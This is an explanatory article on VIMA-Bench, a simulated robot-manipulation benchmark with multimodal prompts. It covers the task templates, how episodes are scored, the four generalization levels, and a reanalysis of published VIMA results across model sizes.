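# VIMA-Bench: a simulated test of how far robot policies generalize from multimodal prompts

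## Multimodal prompts and the simulated table

VIMA-Bench is a simulated benchmark for robot manipulation, which means picking up, moving and arranging objects. A simulated robot arm stands at a table, and each test's instruction mixes words with pictures. A picture can show an object to move, how the table should look at the end, or one moment of a movement to copy. The benchmark has 17 task templates and four levels of novelty, from familiar tasks with the objects in new places to tasks not seen in training. Jiang, Gupta and colleagues (2022) introduced the benchmark in *VIMA*, along with a robot-control program of the same name (short for VisuoMotor Attention) that they trained and tested on it.

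### Policies and behavioural cloning

The benchmark scores a policy, which is a program, here a neural network, that takes the instruction and the robot's observations so far and outputs the next action. Jiang and colleagues write it as $\pi(a_t \mid \mathcal{P}, \mathcal{H})$, the probability of taking action $a_t$ at step $t$ given the prompt $\mathcal{P}$ and the history $\mathcal{H} = [o_1, a_1, o_2, a_2, \dots, o_t]$ of observations and actions up to that point. The history matters because some tasks end with the robot putting an object back where it came from, and the latest camera image no longer shows where that was.

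They trained VIMA by behavioural cloning, which means fitting the network to predict the action that a demonstrator took in each situation. For a demonstration with $T$ steps, training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to make this sum as small as possible:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} -\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid \mathcal{P}, \mathcal{H})$$

Here $a_t$ is the demonstrator's action. If the network gives that action a probability of 1, the step adds nothing to the sum. A probability of 0.5 adds about 0.7 and a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6, so training corrects the network most strongly where it gave the demonstrator's action a low probability. The network trains only on a fixed set of recordings and does not practise in the simulator.

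An action in VIMA-Bench is a short list of positions and rotations, and VIMA chooses each number on the list from a fixed set of values. It picks one of 50 positions along the short side of the table and one of 100 along the long side, in steps of about a centimetre, and one of 50 values for each number that describes a rotation. *Mastering Robot Manipulation with Multimodal Prompts through Pretraining and Multi-task Fine-tuning* (2023), which builds a later policy on VIMA's, notes that VIMA makes each of these choices independently.

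Training penalises any departure from the demonstrator's choice, while the benchmark scores whether the robot finished the task. A block that lands one centimetre from the demonstrator's spot counts as an error in training, but it may still be well inside the bowl. A network can also match the demonstrator on nearly every step and fail the task because of the one step it gets wrong.

### One format for several kinds of instruction

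A person can give a robot a task by writing a sentence, supplying a picture of the desired result, or demonstrating the movement once for the robot to copy (one-shot imitation). Researchers had built robots for each kind of instruction before 2022, but each kind tended to have its own network architecture, training objective, data pipeline and training procedure. Jiang and colleagues argued that this left the field with separate systems that were hard to combine.

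Google Research's *Learning to Manipulate Deformable Objects* describes one of these specialised systems, the Goal-Conditioned Transporter Network. It takes an image of the table as it is and another of the table as it should be, computes visual features for both, and multiplies the features element by element to determine where to pick and place. This is a sensible way to use a goal image, but the network cannot take a written sentence or a video clip as input.

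The alternative came from language models. A user of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could switch it from translating to summarising by changing the text of the prompt, with no change to the network. Jiang and colleagues wanted the same for robots, and their answer was the multimodal prompt: an ordered sequence $\mathcal{P} := [x_1, x_2, \dots, x_l]$ in which every element $x_i$ is either text or an image, in any order. One of the benchmark's prompts, with the images in brackets, reads:

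> Follow this motion for [image of an object]: [frame 1] [frame 2] [frame 3]

This is one-shot imitation written as a prompt. "Rearrange to this [image of the table]" is a prompt that specifies a goal with a picture, and an ordinary instruction is a prompt with few images or none. Because all of these prompts are sequences of text and images, one network can train on all of them at once with a single objective.

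Mixing text and images also allows instructions that would be awkward to give in only one of them. The paper's motivating example is a household robot that fetches a cup of water. A sentence is enough if any cup will do. If the user wants a particular cup, a picture identifies it faster than a description. Some of the benchmark's prompts define a made-up word with pictures, then use it in an instruction.

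Some prompt images show a single object without its surroundings, so they don't show where it is, and the policy has to find the match on the table. Others, such as goal pictures and video frames, show the whole table. The simulator renders both kinds with the same 3D models and textures it uses for the objects on the table, so matching a prompt image to an object is easier than matching a phone photo to a real cup would be.

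The multimodal prompt format is much more general than VIMA-Bench's use of it. Each of the benchmark's 17 templates has fixed wording with slots for images and a few slots for text, such as an angle, a quantity, the name of a texture or an invented noun. The thousands of distinct task instances come almost entirely from putting different objects and textures in those slots rather than from varying the phrasing, so a policy can do very well on the benchmark without being able to handle the way people actually talk.

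### The table, the arm and its two movements

Jiang and colleagues built VIMA-Bench by extending Ravens, a simulator that *Transporter Networks* (Zeng, Florence and colleagues, 2020) introduced with ten tabletop tasks. Ravens runs on PyBullet, a physics engine that computes how rigid objects move and collide. The robot in VIMA-Bench is a UR5, an industrial arm made by Universal Robots, and it works on a 0.5 by 1 metre tabletop.

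At each step the policy receives two colour images of the table, one from the front and one from the top, and a flag indicating whether the tool at the end of the arm (the end effector) is a suction cup or a spatula. The robot uses the suction cup for most tasks and the spatula for those that involve sweeping small objects across the table. According to the benchmark's code repository, vimalabs' *VIMA-Bench* (2023), the simulator also supplies exact outlines of every object for policies that use them, and by default it leaves the arm out of the images so that the robot never blocks its own view.

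The policy does not steer the arm's joints. It chooses where a ready-made movement, or action primitive, should start and end, and the simulator's code does the rest. Each tool has one primitive:

- With the suction cup, the arm picks and places. It moves above the first pose, comes down until it touches something, switches on the suction, lifts, travels to the second pose, lowers the object and lets go.
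- With the spatula, the arm pushes. It sets the blade down at the first pose and drags it in a straight line to the second.

Both poses are planar (elements of SE(2)), each consisting of a position $(x, y)$ on the tabletop and a rotation about the vertical axis. The code stores the rotation as a quaternion, which has four numbers, so a complete action has twelve numbers, six for each pose. The action doesn't specify height because the primitive finds it by touch. To turn an object on the spot, a policy gives the same position twice with two different rotations.

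Grasping takes no skill. *Multi-Task Learning with Sequence-Conditioned Transporter Networks* (2021), which uses the same Ravens primitives, explains that the simulated suction locks the object to the end effector with a fixed constraint. Once held, the object cannot slip or swing, so the hard part is deciding which object to move and where to put it.

Results on Ravens itself support that reading. Zeng and colleagues trained a separate network for each of their ten tasks. The networks took no instruction as input because each had only one task to do. With 100 demonstrations per task, their design scored above 90% on six of the ten. Ravens tasks included stacking pyramids and rearranging rope, which are in some ways more delicate than anything in VIMA-Bench. So by 2020, choosing good pick and place positions on this table was largely tractable. VIMA-Bench added the need to work out from a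 prompt which of many tasks to do, with one network for all of them.

### One episode from prompt to score

In the simplest template, the robot must put one or more objects into a container. If the program selects two objects, the prompt might be: "Put the [image of a red block] and the [image of a blue ring] into the [image of a green bowl]."

The simulator first samples the shapes and textures, then places the block, the ring and the bowl at random positions. It adds distractors, which are objects the task does not need, perhaps a yellow block and a second container. It provides the prompt as text with image slots and the images that fill them, and renders the table from the front and from above.

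The policy has to use these to find the red block and the green bowl, then output two poses, one on the block and one in the bowl. The arm completes the whole pick-and-place movement before the policy acts again. The simulator then renders two new images. The policy adds them and its own last action to the history, then outputs the next pair of poses, for the ring. Two decisions are enough to finish the task. If the block had missed the bowl, the new images would have shown the miss, and the policy could have tried again within the step limit.

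The simulator uses its own record of object positions, not the images, to determine whether the episode succeeded. For this template, every object named in the prompt must lie within the bounds of the right container. Other templates have stricter conditions, and some check the order of the moves as well as the final arrangement. The result is always either success or failure, so an episode that ends with the block in the bowl and the ring still on the table scores zero. Ravens, by contrast, gave partial credit on tasks with several steps.

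The success rate is the share of episodes that succeed, and a policy's overall score is the average of that rate over all the tasks tested. Episodes earn no partial credit, which makes the score easy to interpret but rather coarse. On a template that requires moving two objects, a policy that always moves the first correctly but always fails on the second gets the same score as one that never touches either.

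### The demonstrations and the release

A scripted oracle is a hand-written program that solves a task by reading the simulator's hidden state, including the exact location of every object and the correct interpretation of the prompt. Jiang and colleagues wrote oracles for all 17 tasks and used their demonstrations for behavioural cloning.

VIMA-Data contains about 50,000 successful runs for each of 13 tasks, roughly 650,000 in all. The other four tasks were kept out of training. In *Dataset Card for VIMA-Data*, Jiang, Gupta and colleagues (2023) confirm that an oracle produced every demonstration without human control. Each recording contains the images from both cameras, the object outlines, the state of the end effector and the oracle's actions. The accompanying *Datasheet* by Jiang, Gupta and colleagues recommends 600,000 recordings for training and 50,000 for validation, and dates most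 of the collection to the summer of 2022.

VIMA-Bench provides 50 times as many demonstrations per task as Zeng and colleagues, who gave their networks at most 1,000 per task in simulation. Oracles generate the demonstrations, so adding another thousand takes only computing time, whereas collecting robot data by hand takes human labor.

The paper first circulated in October 2022, and Jiang and colleagues presented it that year at a workshop of NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. The full version appeared in July 2023 in the proceedings of ICML, another major conference in the field. In the workshop abstract, Jiang and colleagues wrote that VIMA beat "prior SOTA methods" (state of the art), but they changed the phrase to "alternative designs" in the ICML version. The later wording is more accurate because no existing method accepted multimodal prompts, so the team had to adapt other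 groups' architectures to compare them with VIMA.

The team released the simulator and task code under the permissive MIT licence, and the demonstrations under a Creative Commons licence that requires only attribution. Its GitHub account, vimalabs, also has trained copies of VIMA in seven sizes, from 2 million to 200 million parameters, and a script for watching the arm carry out a prompt.

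## The seventeen tasks

Jiang and colleagues sort the 17 templates into six families: simple object manipulation (tasks 1 to 3), visual goal reaching (4 and 5), novel concept grounding (6 to 9), one-shot video imitation (10 and 11), visual constraint satisfaction (12 and 13) and visual reasoning (14 to 17). The families overlap. Task 9 teaches a new verb by showing examples of a movement, so it could equally be grouped with the video tasks. It is more useful to look at whether the policy has to find each piece of information in the pictures, the words or the history of what has already happened on the table.

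The table below shortens the prompts, with pictures in square brackets and text slots in round ones. The action counts are the fewest and most actions the scripted oracle took on each task across all 664,976 demonstrations, as reported in *Investigating the Role of Instruction Variety and Task Difficulty in Robotic Manipulation* (Parekh, Vitsakis and colleagues, 2024). Tasks 8, 10, 13 and 14 have no counts because they are held out.

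| Task | Prompt | Success condition | Fewest–most actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Put the [object] into the [container] | Every object in the prompt lies within the right container | 1–2 |
| 2 | Put the (texture) object in [scene] into the (texture) object | Every object with the first texture lies within the container with the second | 1–3 |
| 3 | Rotate the [object] (angle) degrees | The object is where it started, turned by the right angle | 1–2 |
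| 4 | Rearrange to this [scene] | The target objects match the picture | 1–4 |
| 5 | Rearrange objects to this setup [scene] and then restore | The target objects match the picture, then return to their starting layout within the step limit | 1–7 |
| 6 | [Object A] is (new adjective) than [object B]. Put the (new adjective) [object] into the [container] | The objects with that property lie within the container | 1–2 |
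| 7 | This is a (new noun) [object]. This is a (new noun) [container]. Put a (new noun) into a (new noun) | The target objects lie within the container | 1–3 |
| 8 | Definitions as in 6 and 7, then: Put the (new adjective) (new noun) into the (new noun) | As in 6 and 7 | – |
| 9 | "Twist" is defined as rotating object a specific angle. From [before] to [after]. Now twist all (texture) objects | As in 3, for every object with that texture | 1–3 |
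| 10 | Follow this motion for [object]: [frames] | The object's pose matches the corresponding frame at every step | – |
| 11 | Stack objects in this order: [frames] | The objects match the corresponding frame at every step | 2–2 |
| 12 | Sweep (quantity) [object] into [region] without exceeding [line] | Exactly the right number of target objects lie in the region, with no distractor inside and no target past the line | 1–8 |
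| 13 | Sweep (quantity) [object] into [region] without touching [line] | As in 12, but with no contact with the line | – |
| 14 | Put all objects with the same texture as [container] into it | Every object with that texture lies within the container | – |
| 15 | Put all objects with the same profile as [container] into it | Every object with that outline lies within the container | 2–4 |
| 16 | First put [object] into [container] then put the object that was previously at its (direction) into the same [container] | The object and its correct old neighbour lie within the container | 2–4 |
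| 17 | Put [object] into [container], then [container]. Finally restore it into its original container | The object visits the containers in order and ends in its original one | 3–4 |

The tasks are short, with no demonstration longer than eight actions. The minimum of 1 for task 5 may be a counting error or a quirk of the data, because success requires at least one move out and one move back. Demonstrations can also be longer than necessary. Task 16 requires two moves, but its longest demonstration has four. Parekh and colleagues found that the oracle did not always take the most efficient route, and they infer that a trained policy that recovers from a mistake may have learned to do so from the demonstrations.

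### Simple manipulation and visual goals

In task 1, pictures identify the object and the container, and the words give only the action. In task 2, the words also identify the object and the container, by their textures. A prompt might be "Put the blue spiral object in [scene] into the wooden object", and the policy has to know what a blue spiral texture looks like. A policy that has learned the texture names can find both objects without the scene picture, because distractors on the table never have either of the textures in the prompt.

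Task 3 instead shows the object in a picture and gives the rotation angle in words. The angle is 30, 60, 90, 120 or 150 degrees clockwise. Jiang and colleagues use only shapes without rotational symmetry, because a plain disc looks the same after any turn. To succeed, the robot must also leave the object in its original position.

In the visual goal family, a picture provides nearly all the information in the prompt. The words "Rearrange to this" identify the picture as the goal, and the policy has to compare it with the table and work out which objects to move where. The picture shows the target objects but not necessarily the distractors. Sometimes a distractor occupies a spot where a target object should go, and the robot has to move it first. This takes a little planning because no part of the prompt shows the extra move.

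Task 5 adds the words "and then restore", and with them a need for memory. Suppose a heart-shaped block starts at position A and a cross-shaped block at position B, and the goal picture shows the heart at C and the cross at D. One correct episode goes like this:

1. The robot moves the heart from A to C.
2. It moves the cross from B to D, and the table now matches the picture.
3. It moves the heart from C back to A.
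4. It moves the cross from D back to B.

After the second move, neither the goal picture nor the latest camera images show where the blocks started. The policy has to get the starting positions, A and B, from the history. They appear in the first camera images and as the pick positions in the policy's first two actions, so a policy could complete the second half by replaying those moves with start and end swapped. This is a fairly easy test of memory, because the policy receives the whole history as input at every step and doesn't need to select what to store.

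The third move has a different difficulty. Moving the cross back first would be just as correct, so a policy trained on demonstrations may consider both blocks likely. *Mastering Robot Manipulation with Multimodal Prompts through Pretraining and Multi-task Fine-tuning* uses this case to show what can go wrong when a policy chooses each number of an action independently, as VIMA does. Suppose each of the four position numbers (two for picking, two for placing) has a 50% chance of belonging to the heart's move and a 50% chance of belonging to the cross's. The chance that all four belong to the same block is then

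$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^4 = \tfrac{1}{8}.$$

In the other seven of eight cases, the robot typically reaches for an empty patch of table or puts a block in the wrong place. A trained policy will often favor one block, which raises its chance of success, but the example shows how a policy can identify the task correctly and still fail it.

The restore condition applies only to the target objects, so a distractor that the robot pushed aside can stay there. With three targets and one distractor in the way, task 4 would take four moves and task 5 would take seven. These counts match the longest demonstrations of each task.

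### Invented words

Novel concept grounding means learning a word from the prompt and using it straight away. In task 7 the new words are nouns. The program draws them from a list of four (dax, blicket, wug and zup) and assigns them afresh in every instance. A prompt might be:

> This is a dax [image of a red block]. This is a blicket [image of a green bowl]. Put a dax into a blicket.

The policy has to link each noun to the picture beside it, use those links to interpret the last sentence, find the red block and the green bowl on the table, and output one pick-and-place action. The pictures show what the objects look like, and the words name them and give the instruction. The policy needs no memory of earlier steps. In the next instance "dax" might be a yellow star or even a container, so memorising its meaning during training doesn't help. Jiang and colleagues compare this task to fast-mapping,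 which is what psychologists call a child's ability to learn a word from very few examples.

However, a policy can solve task 7 without linking either noun to an object. Parekh and colleagues point out that VIMA-Bench has a fixed set of shapes that always serve as containers, while the objects to be moved have other shapes. A task 7 prompt shows one movable object and one container, so only one move makes sense, and a policy can treat the task as task 1 with extra words. A prompt that defined two movable objects and then called for only one would be a much better test of whether the policy had learned the nouns.

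Task 6 is harder to solve with a shortcut. Its invented words are comparative adjectives (daxer, blicker, modier and kobar), and in each instance the word means smaller, larger, lighter or darker. The prompt shows pairs of objects, one of them described as, for example, "kobar" than the other. If that object is the bigger one, the policy has to infer that "kobar" means larger and pick the larger of the candidates on the table. The picture in the instruction has a neutral texture, so it doesn't reveal the answer. The policy has to apply a relation between two objects to new ones, whereas in task 7 it only has to match an appearance. Task 8 combines the invented nouns with an invented adjective.

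Task 9 defines a verb, "twist", as a rotation by some angle that the prompt never states. By default the prompt has three examples, each with one picture of an object before the twist and one after. The angle is the same in all three, and it can be any multiple of 30 degrees from 30 to 330. If $\phi$ is the direction an object faces, measured clockwise, the policy has to work out

$$\theta = (\phi_{\text{after}} - \phi_{\text{before}}) \bmod 360^\circ.$$

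Suppose the first example shows a letter R turning from 10 to 130 degrees, the second a heart turning from 200 to 320, and the third an L-shaped block turning from 300 through zero to 60. Each turns by 120 degrees. The prompt ends with "Now twist all wooden objects." If two of the three objects on the table are wooden, the policy has to find both and turn each by 120 degrees without shifting it. The wooden objects need not resemble anything in the examples.

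The policy gets the angle from pictures and learns which objects to turn from a word. To turn the second wooden object, it also needs a little memory. The latest image shows two wooden objects at various angles, and without the history the policy cannot tell which one it has already turned.

Task 9 needs the same movement as task 3. The main difference is that the policy has to read the angle from pictures instead of text. Jiang and colleagues report that VIMA passed almost every episode of task 3 but fewer than one in five of task 9. Picking one of the 11 possible angles at random would be right about 9% of the time on the first attempt, so VIMA was not far above guessing. *Mastering Robot Manipulation* suggests that one reason is that VIMA passes the prompt's pictures through a language model trained only on text. Early experiments for that paper indicated that the language model often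 loses details such as an object's rotation.

### Videos and sweeping

The two video tasks give almost all of the instruction as a sequence of frames. In task 10, a picture identifies the object to move, and the frames show the poses it should pass through. The object starts where the first frame shows it. Another object sits in the centre of both the video scene and the robot's table, but its texture differs between them, so the two scenes never match exactly. The policy has to infer the movement from the changes between frames and keep track of how far through the video it is. A robot that moves the object directly to its final position fails, because the success condition covers every step.

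Task 11 uses several blocks of the same shape with different textures. In each step of the video, one block moves onto another or to an empty spot. Every demonstration has exactly two actions. The words "Stack objects in this order" identify the task but not which block to move, so the policy can determine that only from the textures in the frames.

Tasks 12 and 13 require the robot to sweep objects into a three-sided rectangle. The prompt's pictures show the objects to sweep, the rectangle and a line that limits the movement. Its words give the quantity (any, one, two, three or all) and the rule about the line. By default, there are one to five target objects and an equal number of distractors of the same shape in another colour. The spatula pushes whatever lies in its path, so it can sweep in a wrong object along with the right one. Choosing the path therefore takes more care than choosing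 a spot for an object held by suction. Memory matters less, because the camera images show how many objects are already inside.

The two sweeping prompts differ by one word, "exceeding" or "touching", and only the "exceeding" version is in the training data. That version is also the only training task that uses the spatula. As Parekh and colleagues note, a policy can therefore associate the spatula with this task and start sweeping without understanding the instruction.

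### Visual reasoning

In tasks 14 and 15, the policy has to find every object on the table that shares one property with a pictured container. The prompt specifies either "same texture" or "same profile". Profile means the outline seen from above, so a block matches a pallet because both are rectangular, and a ring matches a bowl because both are circular. The label "reasoning" overstates what these tasks require, since the policy only has to compare appearances, but it does have to ignore the property that the prompt leaves out. In task 14, for example, an object can have the right texture and a completely different shape.

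Tasks 16 and 17 depend on how the table looked earlier. In task 16 the robot puts an object into a container, then adds whichever object was previously to its north, south, east or west. Once the first object has moved, the latest image no longer shows which objects were its neighbours. The policy has to recover the first object's old position from the history, which includes that position in the policy's own first action, as in task 5.

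In task 17 the robot moves an object through a series of containers and finally back to the one it started in. The shortest demonstrations have three actions, the number needed to visit two containers and return. A policy may be able to solve the task without remembering where the object started, because Parekh and colleagues list the default number of distractors as zero. If the table holds only the original container and the two in the prompt, the policy can identify the original as the only one the prompt doesn't picture.

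### What a pass or a fail conceals

All-or-nothing scoring is harshest on the longer tasks, because a policy that gets only the last move wrong still scores zero. Suppose a policy gets each move right 90% of the time and cannot repair its mistakes. It will pass 90% of episodes that take one move, but only $0.9^4 \approx 66\%$ of those that take four and $0.9^7 \approx 48\%$ of those that take seven. The success rate alone therefore cannot show whether a policy with a low score on task 5 has failed to learn what "restore" means, or has learned it but had more moves in which to make a mistake.

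It also doesn't distinguish between different kinds of mistake. In task 12 a policy can fail by sweeping in a distractor, which suggests trouble with colours, by pushing a target past the line, which suggests poor control of the movement, or by miscounting, which suggests a problem with the quantity word. Telling these apart requires looking at the episodes.

Some passes are also less impressive than they appear. The success condition for task 1 requires the right objects to be in the container, but it doesn't require the wrong ones to be out of it. Parekh and colleagues show an episode in which a policy given a nonsense instruction kept putting objects into the container until the episode counted as a success. They allowed up to ten actions per episode, more than Jiang and colleagues' default, and each additional action is another chance to meet the condition by correcting an error or by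 luck.

Averaging over tasks hides even more, because the average doesn't show which tasks a policy fails. On the 13 training tasks, a policy that always fails task 9 and always passes the other 12 scores 92%, about the same as a policy that fails 8% of the time on every task. Per-task results are therefore much more informative than the average.

### Thousands of instances from one sentence

To create a task instance with the vimalabs code, the user supplies the task's name, the settings for the level of novelty and a seed. The seed is a number that determines the random choice of shapes, textures and positions.

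If a version of task 1 had 10 movable shapes, 3 container shapes and 20 textures, one object and one container could look $10 \times 20 \times 3 \times 20 = 12{,}000$ different ways, before counting distractors or positions on the table. All 12,000 instances would have the same sentence, the same tool and the same one-move solution.

By comparison, task 3 has only five angles, task 12 five quantities and task 16 four directions, and the invented words come from lists of four. Texture names are the main exception among the text slots. Because the rest of the wording is fixed, a word or two often identifies the template. Among the training tasks, only task 3 starts with "Rotate" and only task 11 with "Stack". A policy can learn to use such words as task labels without learning how the rest of the sentence fits together.

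Parekh and colleagues suspected that this lack of variety encourages policies to rely on the surface form of the prompts. To test this, they had to write their own alternative wordings, such as "Turn the [object] precisely 90 degrees" in place of "Rotate the [object] 90 degrees". They left the invented words, the scenes and the required actions unchanged. Later benchmark designers have moved away from fixed templates. *VLABench* (Zhang, 2025), for example, uses natural instructions that may only imply what the person wants, so the robot first has to work out the task. In VIMA-Bench the prompt always states the task outright, and on the training tasks it uses a sentence the policy has seen tens of thousands of times.

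## How the four levels hold conditions back

VIMA-Bench never changes the wording of a template, so the novelty in a test comes from the objects on the table or, at the highest level, from the task itself. Jiang and colleagues divide the tests into four levels. They write that each level lies further from the training data than the one before and is "thus strictly harder". The distance does increase from L1 to L3, but their results contradict the claim that each level is strictly harder.

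| Level | New at test | Already in the training data | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, placement | Where the objects lie and which way they face | The exact prompt, with the same shapes and textures | 1–7, 9, 11, 12, 15, 16, 17 (13 tasks) |
| L2, combination | Pairings of a shape with a texture | Each shape and each texture separately | The same 13 |
| L3, new objects | Shapes and textures | The task and its wording | The same without task 12 (12 tasks) |
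| L4, new tasks | The task, its prompt template and its success condition | Other tasks with the same arm and movements | 8, 10, 13, 14 (4 tasks) |

Jiang and colleagues give no reason for leaving task 12 out of L3. Without it, L3 tests new objects only with the suction cup.

### One task through three levels

Take task 1, and suppose the training data includes the prompt "Put the [red block] into the [green bowl]".

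At L1 the policy gets that same prompt, but the block and the bowl are in new places. The oracle's demonstrations also started from random placements, so an L1 episode is in effect another draw from the process that produced the training data, like the ordinary test set in most of machine learning. Parekh and colleagues note that a policy that fails here cannot cope with positions beyond those in its demonstrations.

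At L2 the prompt might be "Put the [red star] into the [green bowl]", when the training data had red objects and stars but never a red star. A policy that has memorised each object as a whole will have much more trouble with this than one that has learned shape and texture separately.

At L3, the object might be a heart with a zigzag pattern, although neither hearts nor zigzags appeared in training. The new object appears in the prompt's picture as well as on the table.

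These objects are invented for illustration. The paper's text does not list the real shapes, textures and pairings that Jiang and colleagues held back. The released code contains the settings for each level and task in a dictionary called PARTITION_TO_SPECS, which vimalabs tells users to load to recreate the paper's tests. Using the same settings matters when comparing papers, because two groups that hold back different textures are running different L3 tests.

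On task 1, the VIMA model with 92 million parameters succeeded in 100% of episodes at L1, 100% at L2 and 99% at L3. The L3 result is less surprising than it sounds, because the policy only has to find the object that looks like the picture in the prompt, which doesn't require a concept of a heart.

New placements and new objects can both be much harder than they are in VIMA-Bench. *An Evaluation Framework for Compositional, Semantic, and Spatial Generalization in Robotics* reports a consistent drop when familiar objects appear in spatial arrangements unlike those in training. In one example, policies correctly pick a tomato on the left, but when the tomato is on the right, all but one still go for the object on the left. Performance also fell sharply on unseen object categories, and policies trained on a red bell pepper had trouble identifying a green one. VIMA-Bench's L1 doesn't move objects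 to a part of the table not used in the demonstrations, and its L3 usually supplies a picture of what to look for.

What L3 tests also depends on where the policy gets its information about objects. VIMA uses a separate object detector, which Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned on 22,741 images from the training tasks. In L3, this detector has to find shapes that weren't in those images. They acknowledge that it may detect unfamiliar shapes poorly, although in their tests the policy performed almost as well with it as with perfect detection. Parekh and colleagues instead gave their policies the simulator's exact outlines. That is a reasonable way to isolate the policy, but it means their L3 no longer tests whether the robot can pick out a new object from the image.

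### Is each level harder than the last?

The 92M-parameter VIMA averages 79.3% at L1, 80.1% at L2 and 81.9% at L3, which suggests that these three levels don't get progressively harder.

The 0.8-point difference between L1 and L2 is too small to mean much. Because the scores are all multiples of 0.5, Parekh and colleagues infer that Jiang and colleagues ran 200 episodes per task. Each average would then have a standard error of about 0.6 points, so two averages would often differ by 0.8 points by chance.

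The rise at L3 needs a different explanation. An obvious suspect is the missing task, since an average over 12 tasks isn't comparable with an average over 13. But VIMA does well on task 12, passing 92% of its L1 episodes, so removing it lowers the L1 average. The 13 scores at L1 add up to 1,031.5, which gives

$$\frac{1031.5 - 92.0}{12} \approx 78.3.$$

On the same 12 tasks, the average score rises by 3.6 points, more than you would expect from the published averages. Two tasks account for the entire increase. Task 11 (stacking blocks in the order a video shows) goes from 80.5% to 94.5%, and task 17 (moving an object through several containers and back) goes from 48.5% to 82.5%. Scores on the other ten tasks fall by a total of 4.5 points, or less than half a point each on average.

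The same calculation for all seven sizes of VIMA shows that the rise is fragile. The changes below come from the unrounded averages over the 12 shared tasks.

| Parameters | L1, published | L1 without task 12 | L3, published | Change on the same 12 tasks | Task 17, L1 → L3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2M | 76.5 | 77.6 | 77.3 | −0.3 | 63.0 → 39.0 |
| 4M | 79.2 | 78.3 | 77.8 | −0.5 | 51.0 → 43.5 |
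| 9M | 77.4 | 79.0 | 78.5 | −0.5 | 63.5 → 46.5 |
| 20M | 77.1 | 77.5 | 77.3 | −0.2 | 47.5 → 29.5 |
| 43M | 78.2 | 79.0 | 81.8 | +2.9 | 51.5 → 84.0 |
| 92M | 79.3 | 78.3 | 81.9 | +3.6 | 48.5 → 82.5 |
| 200M | 81.5 | 80.6 | 78.7 | −1.9 | 43.0 → 43.5 |

For VIMA, L3 is neither reliably harder nor reliably easier than L1. In the published averages, VIMA scores higher on L3 than on L1 at five of the seven model sizes. When both levels are averaged over the same 12 tasks, it scores higher on L3 at only two sizes, and most of the gain at each comes from task 17. The four smallest models then score lower on L3 by half a point or less, which is well within chance. For the 2M, 9M and 20M models, the published rise comes entirely from L3 leaving out task 12, on which they did fairly badly.

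Task 17 looks like an accident of the individual training run. Parekh and colleagues trained the same design again, and their version fell from 73.5% at L1 to 21.5% at L3 on this task, which accounts for most of the drop in its average from 79.3% to 72.3%. The task that made L3 look easier in one run therefore made it look harder in another. (Their paper also prints 70.4% as the L3 average of the original 200M model, but the twelve scores in that row average 78.7%, as Jiang and colleagues reported.)

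Other policies do score progressively lower as the levels rise. VIMA-Gato, one of the alternative designs in the original paper, takes in image patches instead of object tokens. At 92M parameters, its average over the 12 shared tasks falls from 54.3% at L1 to 50.8% at L2 and 45.6% at L3. On task 15, where the robot collects every object with the same outline as a container, VIMA-Gato drops from 85% at L1 to 44% at L3, while VIMA stays at about 99%.

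### Distance from the training data and difficulty

A test's distance from the training data and its difficulty are separate properties, though Jiang and colleagues infer the second from the first. Distance depends on what was in the training data, while difficulty also depends on the policy and on many factors besides novelty, such as the number of moves and how closely the distractors resemble the target.

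In Task 11, only texture distinguishes the blocks. VIMA did better on it at L3 than at L1 at all seven sizes, by almost 10 points on average, and the three alternative designs did so in 17 of 21 cases. Since the pattern holds across so many policies, the L3 version of the task is probably easier. One plausible cause is that the new textures contrast more sharply with each other than the familiar ones do, though the scores don't show that this is the most likely explanation.

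On Task 16, which involves finding an object's former neighbour, two policies do well with familiar objects but much worse with new ones. The 200M VIMA model scores 76.5% at L1 and 75% at L2, but only 46% at L3, where the objects are new. One of Parekh and colleagues' image-patch policies scores 95.5%, 94.5% and 44% at the same levels. The six smaller VIMA models score between 37.5% and 48.5% at every level.

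The smaller models showed no drop on task 16 because their scores started low. Stable performance from L1 to L3 therefore indicates good generalization only if the scores are high. On task 9, the 92M VIMA scores 14%, 19.5% and 13%, which is stable but too low to count as successful generalization.

### Why L4 is a different kind of test

L1, L2 and L3 share 12 tasks, so a policy's score on each task can be compared across those levels. L4 shares no tasks with them. The 92M VIMA falls from 81.9% at L3 to 49.6% at L4, but the averages don't show whether it does worse because the tasks are new or because L4's four tasks would be hard even with training.

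VIMA fails most episodes of task 9, for example, even though it trained on that task. If Jiang and colleagues had held task 9 out of training, the same low score would have looked like a failure to generalize to a new task. Measuring how much a task's novelty lowers the score would require training a second copy of the policy with the held-out tasks included and comparing it with the first. The existing oracles could supply the extra demonstrations.

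The definition of L4 calls for new tasks and new prompt templates but doesn't mention new objects, so L4 isn't simply L3 with something added. The held-out tasks aren't all equally new, since some are much closer to a training task than others.

L4 has only four tasks, so each one contributes up to 25 points to the average. The 92M model averages 49.6% because it almost always passes two tasks and never passes the other two, so the average doesn't reflect its performance on any one task. Jiang and colleagues plot the drop from L1 to L4 alongside the drops to L2 and L3, as if all three were steps on one scale. Comparing different policies on L4 is fair because they all face the same four tasks, but the size of the drop from L3 to L4 is harder to interpret.

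### What stays the same at every level

*A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) sorts test changes by whether they alter what the robot sees, the instruction it receives or the movement the task requires. Some changes alter more than one of these. In the paper's example task, "put carrot on plate", asking for "the orange object" instead of the carrot changes only the instruction, because the scene and the correct movement stay the same.

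By that scheme, L1 changes the image and the movement together, since an object in a new place needs a new pick position. L2 and L3 change the object on the table along with its picture in the prompt. No level changes only the look of the scene or only the phrasing of the instruction. More specifically, all four levels keep these things fixed:

- **The cameras.** The front and top views always come from the same positions.
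- **The lighting and background.** Parekh and colleagues, who also left these alone, name them as important things to test before using a policy on a real robot.
- **The table and the robot.** The arm, its two tools and the workspace never change.
- **The movements.** Even a new task uses only the ready-made pick-and-place and push.
- **The wording within a task.** L4 brings new sentences, but only because it brings new tasks.
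- **The role of each shape.** Containers stay containers, so the robot never has to put one ordinary block on top of another in task 1.

Jiang and colleagues say that realism was not their main aim, and keeping the scene constant makes it easier to isolate the effect of a new object or task. But it also lets a policy rely on anything that never changes. *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) instead evaluates policies in simulated domains kept entirely out of training.

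A factor outside the four levels can lower scores more than moving up a level does. When Jiang and colleagues added one extra distractor to every task, the 200M VIMA's average fell from 81.5% to 78.5% on L1 and from 78.7% to 72.9% on L3. Without the extra distractor, moving from L1 to L2 had not lowered its average.

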